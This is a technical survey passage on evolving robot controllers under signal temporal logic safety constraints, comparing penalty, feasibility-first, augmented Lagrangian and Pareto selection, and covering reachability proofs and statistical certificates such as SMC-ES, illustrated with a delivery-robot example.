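Neural networks are hard to inspect, so some researchers evolve behaviour trees instead. A behaviour tree is a branching plan whose nodes check conditions or carry out actions and report success or failure. Neupane and Goodrich (2022), in *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees*, used those reports as fitness for a swarm of 100 simulated agents that had to gather food or clear debris from a nest. An agent earned 1 point when an action achieved its intended result and 1 point when its whole tree succeeded, and it lost 2 points when it violated a constraint. It also earned credit for exploring and for using varied behaviours.

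The swarm succeeded in 75% of 64 runs, compared with 9.3% for an earlier system with hand-made fitness functions, although the new system also changed the structure of the trees. The score comes from a set of logical checks, not from a temporal-logic formula. It adds up points, so two achievements cancel one violation. The agents also worked well only while they kept evolving. Of 3,235 evolved programs, 97.8% could do just one part of the job, so copies of the best one failed as soon as evolution stopped. This need for continued evolution would rule the method out for a machine that has to pass a safety assessment before use.

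Few recent papers evolve controllers directly against STL or LTL formulas. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) used genetic programming to find controllers for STL specifications. *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas* (2023) cites a paper that combines evolution, behaviour trees and a form of LTL for finite runs. Curcio and colleagues evolve neural networks against explicit safety requirements, but express these as unsafe states and minimum rewards.

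Much of the recent work uses language models to write the controller variants. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolve controllers as readable programs and score them on task-specific objectives. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model visual feedback on how a controller behaved, and reports results comparable to a strong reinforcement-learning method on two standard control problems. In *LEMCA* (2026), a language model combines parent programs and keeps a log of findings from earlier evaluations.

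Robustness would fit into these systems easily, because they already run each program and score the result. A monitor's output could also show the language model which predicate set the score and when, for example that the robot was 0.3 m from a person at second 8. A model that edits the program's code might be able to use that information, which random mutation cannot.

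## Treating safety as a constraint instead of a score

In the searches described so far, a collision lowers a candidate's score, but the candidate can make up the loss by doing better on other parts of the task. To prevent this, a designer can take safety out of the score and make it a constraint. No amount of progress then compensates for violating the constraint, and candidates that satisfy it are scored only on the rest of the task, with no credit for extra clearance.

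For the delivery robot, the natural constraint is G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5), and the objective is the goal margin. The violation is how far the robot's closest approach to a person falls short of 0.5 m, or zero if it does not. Run B, which keeps clear of people but stops 2 m from the goal, has an objective of −1.7 and no violation. Run C, which hits someone and then reaches the goal, has an objective of 0.2 and a violation of 0.5 m. Ordinary robustness ranks C above B. Evolutionary algorithms commonly handle constraints in four ways, which differ in how they rank these two runs.

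### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the objective:

fitness = goal margin − w × violation

B scores −1.7 whatever the weight w, and C scores 0.2 − 0.5w, so B, the harmless run, wins only if w exceeds 3.8. At w = 3.8, a run can offset each metre of lost clearance with 3.8 m of extra progress.

A weight that is large enough for this pair may be too small for others. A robot that comes 5 cm too close to someone and then arrives scores 0.2 − 0.05w, so it beats B unless w exceeds 38. As with a penalty on contact, no finite weight rules out such trades. A very large weight makes them rare, but a single colliding run can then dominate the next step of an algorithm that uses the size of the scores.

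### Safe candidates first

Feasibility-first selection does without a price and compares candidates by three rules:

- A candidate that meets the constraint beats one that violates it.
- If both meet it, the one with the better objective wins.
- If both violate it, the one with the smaller violation wins.

B therefore ranks above C, whether the simulator records metres or centimetres. The rules also correct the ranking when a person stands on the goal. Worst-case robustness favoured a robot that moved in to 0.4 m, but the rules favour the one that stops at 0.5 m. Katz and Peled follow the same principle when they prioritise safety over liveness in evolved programs.

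A candidate should count as safe only if it meets the constraint in every scenario. As with worst-case fitness, one impossible scenario can distort the search. If a person starts 0.4 m from the robot, every candidate is unsafe, so the size of the violation decides every comparison and delivery performance never affects the ranking. The designer has to remove such a scenario or give the robot a few seconds to back away before the clearance requirement begins. With several constraints, comparing unsafe candidates also means adding violations measured in different units, which brings back the scale problem for that part of the ranking.

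Curcio and colleagues use a similar rule to decide which controller to record as the best so far. Their search may pass through unsafe controllers, but it records only those that have no violations in any stored scenario and a higher worst-case reward than the previous best. Any of the other methods could easily add this safeguard.

### Weights that adapt during the search

An augmented Lagrangian adjusts the price as the search proceeds. Let J(θ) be the objective for a controller with parameters θ, and let c(θ) be the amount by which it breaks the constraint, negative if it has room to spare. In the form that Curcio and colleagues use, the fitness for one constraint is

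h(θ) = J(θ) − λ · c̃(θ) − (μ/2) · c̃(θ)², where c̃(θ) = max( c(θ), −λ/μ )

The multiplier λ is an adjustable weight on the constraint, and μ sets the strength of an additional squared penalty. The maximum limits how much credit a candidate gets for satisfying the constraint by more than required. With several constraints, the corresponding terms for each are subtracted.

The squared penalty alone is not enough because it is almost zero for a tiny violation. Suppose each metre of lost clearance gains the robot 2 m of progress, and μ is 100. Without λ, the fittest robot comes 2 cm too close. With λ = 2, the λ term cancels the gain and the fittest robot has no violation. The designer doesn't need to know this value of λ in advance, because the algorithm can find it.

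Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms*, run a complete evolutionary search with fixed weights, replace λ with max(0, λ + μ · c), using the best candidate's c, and search again. They multiply μ by a constant if the violation exceeds a tolerance and divide it by the same constant otherwise. Curcio and colleagues update the weights from averages over the population.

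Suppose μ stays at 2 and the best candidate in each round violates the constraint by 0.5 m, as C does. Then λ rises by 1 per round:

| λ | Fitness of B | Fitness of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.70 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −1.46 | −0.55 |
| 2 | −1.06 | −1.05 |
| 3 | −0.66 | −1.55 |

After three updates, B is clearly ahead. But λ falls again once the best candidates satisfy the safety constraint with a margin, so C can later regain the lead. This is a good reason to keep a separate record of the best safe controller.

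### Ranking on several objectives

Pareto ranking treats clearance and progress as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Run B has more clearance than run C, but C gets closer to the goal, so neither dominates the other and the search keeps both. Both dominate run D, which hits a person and stops short of the goal. Run A, which keeps clear and reaches the goal, dominates all three.

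Keeping C may be useful until something like A appears, because crossover might combine C's ability to reach the goal with B's ability to avoid people. The population will still contain controllers that hit people, though, so the designer must choose the final controller from those that meet the constraint.

Pareto ranking also keeps some useless candidates. Nothing dominates the robot that backs furthest away from everyone, because it has the greatest clearance. Using violation instead of clearance as the objective solves this. All safe robots then tie on safety, and B dominates a robot that never moves. With ten objectives, most candidates beat each other on at least one, so selection has little basis for choosing between them.

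### How adaptive weights perform

Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis compared an augmented Lagrangian with a penalty that grows during the search. Both versions used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. A run succeeded if it came within 0.001 of the best possible objective with a total violation of at most 0.0001. On four of ten test problems, both methods succeeded every time. The largest differences were on these:

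| Problem | Augmented Lagrangian | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 78 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 |
| Power terms | 100 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Egg-holder | 100 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Double integrator | 11 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The double integrator, a standard model of a mass moved by a force, is the closest of these problems to a control task. All 25 augmented-Lagrangian runs met the success criteria at some point, and the runs that no longer met them at the end still satisfied the constraint and fell short only on the objective. The growing-penalty method ended with a median violation of 0.023, more than 200 times the tolerance. It also used far less computing time, about 4 seconds compared with 54, so the comparison somewhat favours the augmented Lagrangian.

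In a second test, which isolates the effect of the multiplier better, Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis stopped updating λ but kept the rest of the procedure. Success rates stayed as high as before on problems where the best value of λ was zero, meaning that the constraint did not hold back the objective, but every run failed on the four problems where it was not zero. The delivery robot's problem resembles those four whenever a person stands between the robot and its goal.

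The results also depend on the search algorithm used inside the procedure. When the cross-entropy method replaced particle swarms, the augmented Lagrangian solved the quadratic problem in 53 of 100 runs and the double integrator in none. Most of the problems were mathematical functions, not simulated machines, and the experiments did not include feasibility-first selection or Pareto ranking.

### Starting without a safe candidate

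If the only constraint is clearance, a random population usually includes a safe candidate, such as a robot that stays put. An initial candidate that meets the constraint is much harder to find if the constraint also covers part of the task.

In *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) studied this with a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot had to save fuel and stay within its working area while satisfying one of two STL formulas. The recurrence formula required it to visit each of two regions at least once in any 100 consecutive time steps. The stabilisation formula required it to enter one of the regions within 450 steps and stay there for 50 steps.

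They trained the controller to maximise

L = J + κ (J_STL − l_STL)

where J is the reward for fuel and position, J_STL is a reward for satisfying the formula, and l_STL is the lowest acceptable value of J_STL. The multiplier κ rises when the controller misses this threshold and falls when it exceeds it. Lagrangian relaxation of this kind has no squared penalty.

Training lasted 600,000 steps and used ten random seeds. When the robot learned from both rewards from the start, it took a long time to approach the threshold for the recurrence formula. Because it rarely satisfied the formula, κ grew so large that fuel had almost no effect on learning. On the stabilisation formula, J_STL stayed well below its threshold of 35 throughout. Ikemoto and Ushio then had the robot learn from the STL reward alone for the first 300,000 steps. It then came close to both thresholds and could use the remaining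 steps to improve its other reward.

An evolutionary search can select only on the constraint until some candidates meet it. A designer can also start with a weaker constraint, such as a clearance of 0.2 m, and increase the clearance to 0.5 m over the generations, or add a hand-written safe controller to the first population.

The threshold in this experiment applies to an average over runs. For the recurrence formula it was −40, and a run that never met the requirement would score about −100. On this threshold alone, a controller could pass despite failing completely in four runs out of ten, if it were perfect in the other six. A constraint on the average, like average fitness, lets good runs make up for bad ones, so a safety constraint should apply to the worst scenario.

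Other Lagrangian methods show a similar gap in published results. Curcio and colleagues list results for six simulated robots with a speed limit. PPO-Lag, a reinforcement-learning method with an adaptive multiplier, had no violations on one robot and average violation costs between 4.9 and 27.7 on the other five. Such methods are designed to keep the cost below a limit, not to eliminate violations.

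### Robots at the limit and robots that stand still

Because extra clearance does not improve fitness, a robot that passes people at exactly 0.5 m will often beat one that takes a wider and slower path. Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis also tested CMA-ES with an augmented Lagrangian, and on five of the ten problems the median violation of its final solutions was between 96% and 98% of the permitted tolerance. In *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025), the same combination moved along the constraint boundary and improved its objective by 1.2% in about 5,000 evaluations, then made no further progress.

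A controller that exactly meets a safety constraint has no margin for error. The usual remedy is to set a stricter limit during the search, for example requiring 0.6 m of clearance to secure 0.5 m, but this rules out some narrow passages. Alternatively, fitness can reward extra clearance up to a cap, as Meng and Fan did with robustness.

Feasibility-first selection can cause the opposite problem by favouring robots that stand still. A parked robot beats every robot that delivers its parcel but once comes a centimetre too close. The first generations may therefore consist mostly of parked robots with identical scores, which would stall the search. It helps to keep some unsafe candidates, as Pareto ranking does, or to reward safe candidates for partial progress.

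Another remedy is to make progress part of the constraint. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, convert a deadline into a limit that tightens over time. In their example, a system starts at position −2 and has to reach 0 or more within five steps, so they require its position at step t to be at least t − 5. For the delivery robot, one could require

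g ≤ 0.3 + 0.6 × (20 − t)

so that it must be within 12.3 m of the goal at the start and within 0.3 m at second 20. A parked robot breaks this limit after half a second, while the tabulated run meets it in all six rows. The limit is stricter than the original formula, however. A robot that waits two seconds at the start to let people pass also breaks it, although it has plenty of time left to arrive.

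### Correcting each action

A constraint can also act on the controller's individual actions instead of on selection. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a neural network to achieve high robustness at low cost, and placed a filter between the network and the machine. At every step, the filter replaces the proposed action with the most similar one that satisfies

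b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(current state)

Here b is a control barrier function, which is positive as long as the machine is safe, and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, b could be d − 0.5. With ten steps a second and α = 0.1, the robot may approach a stationary person at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m outside the 0.5 m limit, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m outside. It can keep getting closer to the limit without crossing it.

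This works regardless of what the network proposes, but only if the next state is predicted correctly and at least one action meets the condition. If someone runs at the robot in a narrow corridor, there may be no such action. Zhao and colleagues built a barrier for an entire STL formula into a planner that samples many random action sequences, much as an evolution strategy samples controllers. In four simulated Mars-rover tasks, this planner was safer than the other versions they tested. However, they proved that the formula is satisfied only for a controller that enforces the exact condition, and the planner uses a faster approximation.

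*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override of this type with a Lagrangian penalty in reinforcement learning. The override prevented all violations by construction. With the penalty, the best saved controllers had violation rates of up to 35% on a simulated quadrotor, and the final controllers reached 59%. On a pendulum, the final rate was 43% ± 49%, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

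An evolutionary search could run every candidate behind such a filter and use task performance alone as fitness. Selection would then not favor controllers that avoid people without the filter's help. A controller that drives straight at people and is stopped only by the filter would score well, but it would be dangerous if the filter failed.

### Safe trials and safe results

A constraint on the final controller does not restrict the candidates tried during the search. Curcio and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, which concerns the finished controller, from safe exploration, which concerns the learning process. In a simulator, only safe deployment matters, because collisions hurt nobody and help the search locate the limits. If each candidate runs on a real robot, every trial has to be safe. None of the four selection methods ensures this, because they evaluate a candidate only after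 it has run.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) presents a method that keeps the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic constraint above a chosen level throughout learning. The method switches between two policies and adjusts how often it uses each according to a confidence interval for the satisfaction rate. That may be adequate when a failure does little harm. But at a level of 95%, a search with 120,000 runs, like the one in the earlier example, could still contain 6,000 violations.

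*CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that tries to avoid unsafe trials altogether. It starts from "safe seeds", candidates already known to be safe, and uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a safety measurement can change as the parameters change. Suppose a controller must stay at least 0.5 m from people and keeps 0.9 m away, and changing its parameters by one unit can alter this distance by at most 2 m. Every controller within 0.2 units is then also safe, because the distance can shrink by at most 0.4 m. The algorithm draws such a region around each recent safe candidate. If CMA-ES proposes a controller outside all of these regions, the algorithm moves the proposal to the edge of the closest one before testing it.

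The bound is unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates it by fitting a smooth function to the candidates from the last five generations and taking the function's steepest slope. If data are scarce or a trial is unsafe, it raises the estimate, which shrinks the regions. On standard test functions, the method found the best solution with few or no unsafe trials, while existing methods did not reduce unsafe trials much. One existing method, "violation avoidance", redraws a candidate if the closest one already tested was unsafe.

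These tests assumed that measuring the same candidate twice gives the same result, which is not true of a robot among people. The method also depends on small parameter changes having limited effects. That is plausible when tuning speeds and distances, but not when genetic programming replaces a whole branch of a program.

The earlier comparison *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) found that results depended on the number and location of the safe seeds, the strictness of the threshold and the number of unsafe trials allowed. It concluded that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become so.

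Uchida and colleagues suggest that the number of spare robots can set the limit on unsafe trials. This makes sense when a failed trial damages only the robot. If a failed trial could injure a passer-by, the limit is zero, and an estimated bound cannot guarantee zero unsafe trials. The designer would then do better to search in simulation and make any final adjustments on the real robot in an empty corridor, with dummies in place of people.

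## From passing simulations to a certificate

Every search described so far judges controllers only by the scenarios in which they ran, so passing those scenarios doesn't guarantee that a controller will satisfy its formula in others. For example, a delivery-robot controller that violates its formula in 5% of all possible scenarios would still satisfy it in all of 20 randomly chosen ones about 36% of the time. The risk of accepting such a controller is greater if the search uses the same 20 scenarios throughout, because it tries thousands of candidates on them and keeps those that do well, some only by luck.

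A certificate is a proof or a statistical bound that states the conditions under which a controller satisfies the formula, and with what certainty. Researchers have obtained proofs for evolved controllers of small systems, and statistical bounds for evolved neural networks that control much more complicated ones. Both kinds came at the end of a loop in which each failure helped improve the next controller.

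### Evolving against counterexamples

The loop alternates between looking for a controller and looking for its failures:

1. Evolve a controller that satisfies the formula in every scenario of a small test set.
2. Search outside the test set for a counterexample, a scenario in which this controller violates the formula.
3. If there is one, add it to the test set and go back to step 1.
4. If a sufficiently thorough search finds none, stop and issue the certificate.

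Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Katz and Peled used a simple version, testing short programs on inputs that earlier candidates had failed on.

The delivery robot's first controller might brake for people in front of it but hit someone who steps out of a doorway just as it passes. After that scenario is added to the test set, evolution may produce a controller that slows down at doorways, and the next search may find that it fails when two people come out together. The test set fills up with difficult cases, which are a better use of simulation time than hundreds of runs down an empty corridor.

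Step 2 is called falsification. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, whose work appears below, treat it as an optimisation problem. They keep the controller fixed and vary the scenario to minimise robustness. A scenario with negative robustness is a counterexample. An evolutionary algorithm can also run this search, with scenarios as the candidates and low robustness as fitness. Suppose the only unknown is when a person steps out of the doorway, and the robot's robustness is 0.2 if they do so at second 5 and 0.1 at second 6. The drop suggests trying second 7, but it would not be visible if both runs were recorded only as passes.

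The formula's two halves can interfere with each other here as well. If a run ends with a goal margin of 0.2, robustness stays at 0.2 while the closest approach to a person shrinks from 1.2 m to 0.7 m, so it doesn't guide the search toward a collision. The search may also keep returning scenarios in which the robot is right not to reach the goal because people block the corridor for 20 seconds. It is better to falsify the clearance requirement separately.

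A failed search for counterexamples does not prove that none exist, because the search may have missed them. The certificate therefore requires a method that either covers all scenarios or samples them in a controlled way.

### Breeding controllers and disturbances together

Falsification can also take place during the search for a controller. The aim is then to solve

max over controllers ( min over scenarios ( robustness ) )

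so that the chosen controller does as well as possible in its own worst scenario. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2020), in *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, trained neural networks this way for a vehicle and a quadrotor. The inner minimisation was a falsification problem, and training took less than half as long as with their baseline method.

An evolutionary version maintains two populations, one of controllers and one of disturbances. Controllers gain fitness by surviving the disturbances, and disturbances gain it by causing violations. The populations can cycle through the same adaptations. For example, controllers adapt to people who step out from the left, disturbances shift to the right, and the controllers follow, losing their ability to handle the left. Keeping old counterexamples in the test set reduces this danger.

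Cees Verdier, Niklas Kochdumper, Matthias Althoff and Manuel Mazo combined this kind of joint breeding with a mathematical proof in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (journal version 2022). Their controllers are short formulas that genetic programming builds within a grammar, a list of rules for forming expressions. One grammar allows expressions such as 9.5x₁ + 4.2·t·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are measurements and t is time. In every generation, a version of CMA-ES tunes the numbers in each expression.

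For most of their test systems, Verdier and colleagues split the controller into two parts. The first is a schedule of actions that would satisfy the formula if the machine started in the middle of its starting region and nothing disturbed it. The second compares the machine's actual state with its planned state and corrects the difference. The controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between, as real digital controllers do.

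The search starts with five to ten scenarios, each consisting of a random starting state and a random disturbance. One pass through the loop, which they call a refinement, goes like this:

1. Genetic programming evolves controllers, using the worst robustness over the stored scenarios as fitness.
2. For each stored starting state, a second round of genetic programming evolves a disturbance, written as a formula in t, that makes robustness as low as possible. If any disturbance causes a violation, the algorithm returns to step 1 with the new disturbances.
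3. Once the controller withstands them all, a program computes which states the machine could reach from any permitted starting state under any permitted disturbance.
4. If all of these states are acceptable, the controller has its proof. Otherwise, the algorithm traces a bad state back to a starting state, evolves a disturbance for it, and stores the pair in place of the oldest scenario.

Dropping the oldest scenario keeps simulation fast, but a later controller may fail in that scenario even if an earlier one succeeded. The check in step 3 would reveal the failure, so dropping the scenario can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

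### Computing every state the machine can reach

A reachable set contains every state the machine could be in at a given moment. Suppose the delivery robot follows a fixed schedule, its starting position is uncertain by 0.1 m in either direction, and its speed may deviate from the schedule by up to 0.05 m/s. After four seconds it can be up to 0.3 m ahead of or behind its planned position. If the plan puts it 0.9 m from a person standing still, it will be at least 0.6 m away in every possible run. This calculation covers infinitely many runs, which no number of simulations could do.

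For most machines, nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states. CORA, the tool that Verdier and colleagues used, computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The machine is safe if every state in this larger set is safe. But the method may reject a good controller, because the larger set can include unsafe states that the machine never reaches.

A reachable set also doesn't show which positions belong to the same run, while STL formulas are about runs. Verdier and colleagues therefore translate the STL formula into reachset temporal logic (RTL), which Roehm and colleagues introduced in 2016. The basic RTL statement is that every state in the set at a given time meets a condition. "Always" becomes a series of these statements joined by "and", one for each time step and one for each interval between steps. "Eventually" becomes a series joined by "or".

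If the RTL formula holds, every run satisfies the original STL formula, but the RTL formula can fail even when every run satisfies the STL one. For example, a robot might drive across its goal without stopping, after 12 seconds in its fastest runs and 14 in its slowest. Every run reaches the goal, but the runs are never all there at once, so the RTL version of "eventually" fails. A controller that stops at the goal would pass. The proof method is therefore stricter than the STL formula, though the extra requirement is sensible in this case.

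To measure how far a controller is from passing, Verdier and colleagues extended robustness from single runs to sets. The score for "every state in the set meets the condition" is the smallest margin among those states. The rules for "and" and "or" stay the same. In the example above, the set comes within 0.6 m of the person, so d ≥ 0.5 scores 0.1 at that moment. They proved that the sign of this score is as reliable for RTL formulas as the sign of ordinary robustness is for STL.

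Finding the smallest margin in a continuous set is an optimisation problem, and the optimiser may miss the worst state. A negative result is enough to send the controller back for another refinement. If the result is zero or positive, an SMT solver (a program that can prove or refute statements about numbers) checks whether the condition holds throughout the set. The controller passes only if the solver confirms that it does.

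### Cars, robots and a landing aircraft

The three main test cases come from earlier papers on other methods:

- **Car:** A car travelling at about 20 m/s turns left for one second. Its starting position may lie anywhere in a square with 40 cm sides, and at the end it has to be inside a rectangle of 5 cm by 2 cm, with nearly the right speed and heading. A second version also limits acceleration and steering.
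- **Path planning:** A simple robot has to visit three corners of a square area between seconds 5 and 25 and never leave the area.
- **Aircraft:** A 60-tonne aircraft descends from a height of 55 m. Between seconds 18 and 20 it has to be no higher than 2.5 m and sinking at no more than 0.91 m/s, and until then its speed and descent angle have to stay within limits. The formula uses "until".

Verdier and colleagues ran the search ten times for each case, on 14 processor cores, and every run ended with a proven controller:

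| Case | Refinements, median (range) | Minutes, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 (3–19) | 42 (17–204) |
| Car with input limits | 5 (2–8) | 61 (28–117) |
| Path planning | 2.5 (1–9) | 24 (14–62) |
| Aircraft | 5 (2–16) | 165 (44–423) |

Controllers that had survived both the simulations and the evolved disturbances usually failed the first proof attempt. In one of the car runs, part of the first controller's reachable set ended outside the target rectangle. Some of these failures may be due to the oversized sets, but a designer who had only run simulations would not have known whether the controllers could actually fail.

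Other methods produce controllers much faster. One takes about 10 seconds for the car, and another takes about 700 seconds for the aircraft. The advantage of the evolved controllers is their small size. According to the 2020 preprint of the same paper, the rival method for the aircraft divides the possible states into more than 2.26 million cells and stores the permitted actions for each in a 2.87 MB lookup table. The evolved controller fits in a 916-byte text file. For a fairer comparison, the table can keep only one action per cell, which shrinks it to 0.15 MB, but the evolved controller is still more than 160 times smaller. Even the most complicated of the aircraft controllers computes an action in less than a millionth of a second on a laptop processor.

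A short formula is also something an engineer can read. For a simplified spacecraft that had to bring its state close to zero, Verdier and colleagues let the search build controllers from scratch, without a planned path. One result sets the two control torques to

−2.056x₁ − 2.233x₃ and −2.034x₂ + 2.071x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ describe the spacecraft's state. Eight of the ten runs arrived at the same structure with different numbers.

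The method stops working as systems grow. In a test with a platoon of vehicles that had to accelerate together without colliding, all ten runs succeeded with two vehicles and nine of ten with three. With four vehicles, which takes eight state variables, no run succeeded within 5,000 generations. This may be partly because even the best known four-vehicle solution only just satisfies the formula, leaving hardly any room for error. In general, the search can fail to find a controller even when one exists.

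A proof can also use a Lyapunov-like function instead of reachable sets. The function assigns a number to each state, and if that number changes in the right way along every possible run, the machine must reach its goal safely. Verdier (2020) also evolved controllers together with such functions in *Formal synthesis of analytic controllers*, the doctoral thesis behind this work.

For a robot among people, the hard part is modelling the people. If the only known limit on a person's movement is a top walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the person could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds. In a corridor, the possible positions soon fill the whole space, so no controller that drives through it can be proved safe. The designer could assume that people walk predictably, but then the proof would not apply to a person who suddenly turns round.

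### How many clean runs are enough

Statistical model checking simulates a system a limited number of times, without trying to cover every possibility, and uses hypothesis testing to decide whether the runs provide enough evidence that the system satisfies its specification (Legay and Delahaye, *Statistical Model Checking*, 2010). The controller can be a large neural network, because the method only needs to run it. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) used this approach to check STL formulas for neural-network controllers, including one for driving a car up a hill and another for a two-legged robot.

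The result depends on two limits that the designer sets. The first, ε, is the highest acceptable probability that the controller violates the specification in a randomly drawn scenario. The second, δ, is the accepted risk that the test passes a controller whose violation probability is higher than ε. If both are 1%, passing the test certifies with at least 99% confidence that the controller violates the specification in at most 1% of scenarios.

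Grosu and Smolka (2005), in *Monte Carlo Model Checking*, use a simple rule for the number of runs. If a controller's failure probability is ε, it passes one run with probability 1 − ε and M independent runs with probability (1 − ε)^M. Setting this equal to δ gives

M = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

If M runs pass without a single failure, the designer can issue the certificate. At 99% confidence, the rule requires these numbers of runs:

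| Highest accepted failure probability | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra runs. At a failure probability of 1%, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence increases the number of runs only from 459 to 688.

The test scenarios have to be new, independent and drawn from the distribution the certificate refers to. The scenarios that guided the evolutionary search don't count, because the search selected the controller for passing them.

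A robot that makes 200 deliveries a day could violate its formula twice a day and still meet a certificate that bounds its failure probability at 1%. To show that it fails less than once a year, the designer would need about 336,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with a real robot.

### SMC-ES

The most ambitious use of this idea with evolved controllers is SMC-ES, which Curcio and colleagues presented in July 2026. A forerunner, SNES, appears in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). During learning, SNES prioritizes the constraints until statistical evidence gives enough confidence that the controller meets them, and then prioritizes reward. SMC-ES instead alternates between evolution and a separate test.

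The specification in SMC-ES combines safety constraints with a minimum reward, γ, for every run. It is not an STL formula, but the statistical test works with any condition a program can evaluate as true or false at the end of a run, so an STL monitor could be used instead.

The algorithm draws many starting states and keeps a few representative ones as its first test set. An evolution strategy with an augmented Lagrangian then trains a neural network on this set. To save time, it estimates each step's direction from only the scenarios where the current network has the worst combinations of reward and violations. The algorithm sets γ to the lowest reward that the best safe network receives in any stored scenario, minus a small tolerance.

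The test then draws new scenarios at random. If the network violates a constraint or collects less than γ in any of them, the algorithm adds the failures to the test set and resumes evolution. If the test finds no failure, the network receives its certificate. Fitness is the average over scenarios in the first round, which allows quick progress, and the worst case in later rounds, when the steps are smaller. Curcio and colleagues also limit computing time, because the general problem is undecidable and the test could keep finding counterexamples forever.

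They set ε and δ to 1%, for which the simple rule requires 459 runs, but they report that a certificate took "well over 1000" consecutive successes. They give no formula for this number and refer to an algorithm from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to design a control system for an industrial model with 1,276 equations.

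The extra runs are useful because the loop tests many networks, and each test gives a bad one another chance to pass by luck. If ten networks each failed in 1% of scenarios, and each took the 459-run test, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 10%. Curcio and colleagues' correctness proof covers only a single test. With 1,000 runs, a network that fails 1% of the time has only about a 0.004% chance of passing, so even a hundred tests would keep the total risk below 1%.

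### Verified rewards and published controllers

Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many researchers use to compare learning methods. The robots earn most of their reward for moving fast, and four of them can fall or otherwise reach an unsafe state while walking or running. The table compares the verified minimum reward with the best average reward that other papers report for reinforcement learning:

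| Robot | SMC-ES, verified minimum | Reinforcement learning, best average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |

The humanoid is the hardest of these robots to control, and SMC-ES did better on it than any other method listed. A minimum that held in more than a thousand consecutive runs is a much stricter measure than an average over a handful of training runs, so the table understates how well SMC-ES did. On the ant, however, the gap is too large for the stricter measure to explain fully.

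Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The certificate supports only the weaker claim that, with 99% confidence, the humanoid falls or misses the reward bound in at most 1% of starts drawn from the simulator's default distribution. A thousand runs without a failure make a high failure rate very unlikely, but they cannot show that the humanoid never falls.

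In these tests, the scenarios differed only in their starting state. In a second series, Curcio and colleagues added random errors of about 1% to the sensor readings and motor commands and trained new networks. The new networks also received certificates, but with lower rewards. The humanoid's verified minimum fell to 10,978, and Walker2d's fell by more than a quarter, to 4,722.

Curcio and colleagues also applied the test to 25 controllers that other people had trained for the four robots in the table. These came from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of controllers trained with standard learning algorithms. They checked only whether the robot stayed out of unsafe states, without any requirement on reward. Six of the 25 passed: four for the hopper, one for the ant, one for Walker2d and none for the humanoid.

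This is good evidence that a high average reward does not imply reliable behaviour, even in a simulator without disturbances. But it doesn't show that the other 19 fail more than 1% of the time. A single fall fails the test, and a controller that falls in only 0.5% of runs would almost certainly fall at least once in a thousand runs. The training methods also treated staying upright as one source of reward among others, whereas SMC-ES treats it as a constraint.

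The search needs a lot of computing power. For the humanoid it took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours, or 15 months, on a single core. The reinforcement-learning methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Adding cores brings diminishing returns because they have to exchange the network's weights. On one lightweight task, using eight times as many cores (1,024 instead of 128) made the search only about four times faster, cutting the time from 4.05 to 1.02 hours.

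Most designers will not have a thousand cores, but they can use the test without the search. They could evolve a delivery-robot controller by any of the methods described earlier and then run it in 459 new scenarios. At 20 seconds each, these runs take just over two and a half hours of simulated time, and they number less than 0.5% of the 120,000 runs in the earlier search example.

### What each certificate covers

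Both certificates apply to a particular formula, a particular model of the machine and its surroundings, and a stated range of starting states and disturbances. They differ in how they treat that range:

| | Reachability proof | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios covered | all within stated limits | random draws from a stated distribution |
| Guarantee | no violation in the model | violations in at most a share ε, with confidence 1 − δ |
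| What the method needs | equations for the machine and limits on disturbances | a simulator and a way to draw scenarios |
| Largest evolved example described here | formulas for systems with six state variables | neural networks for a simulated humanoid |

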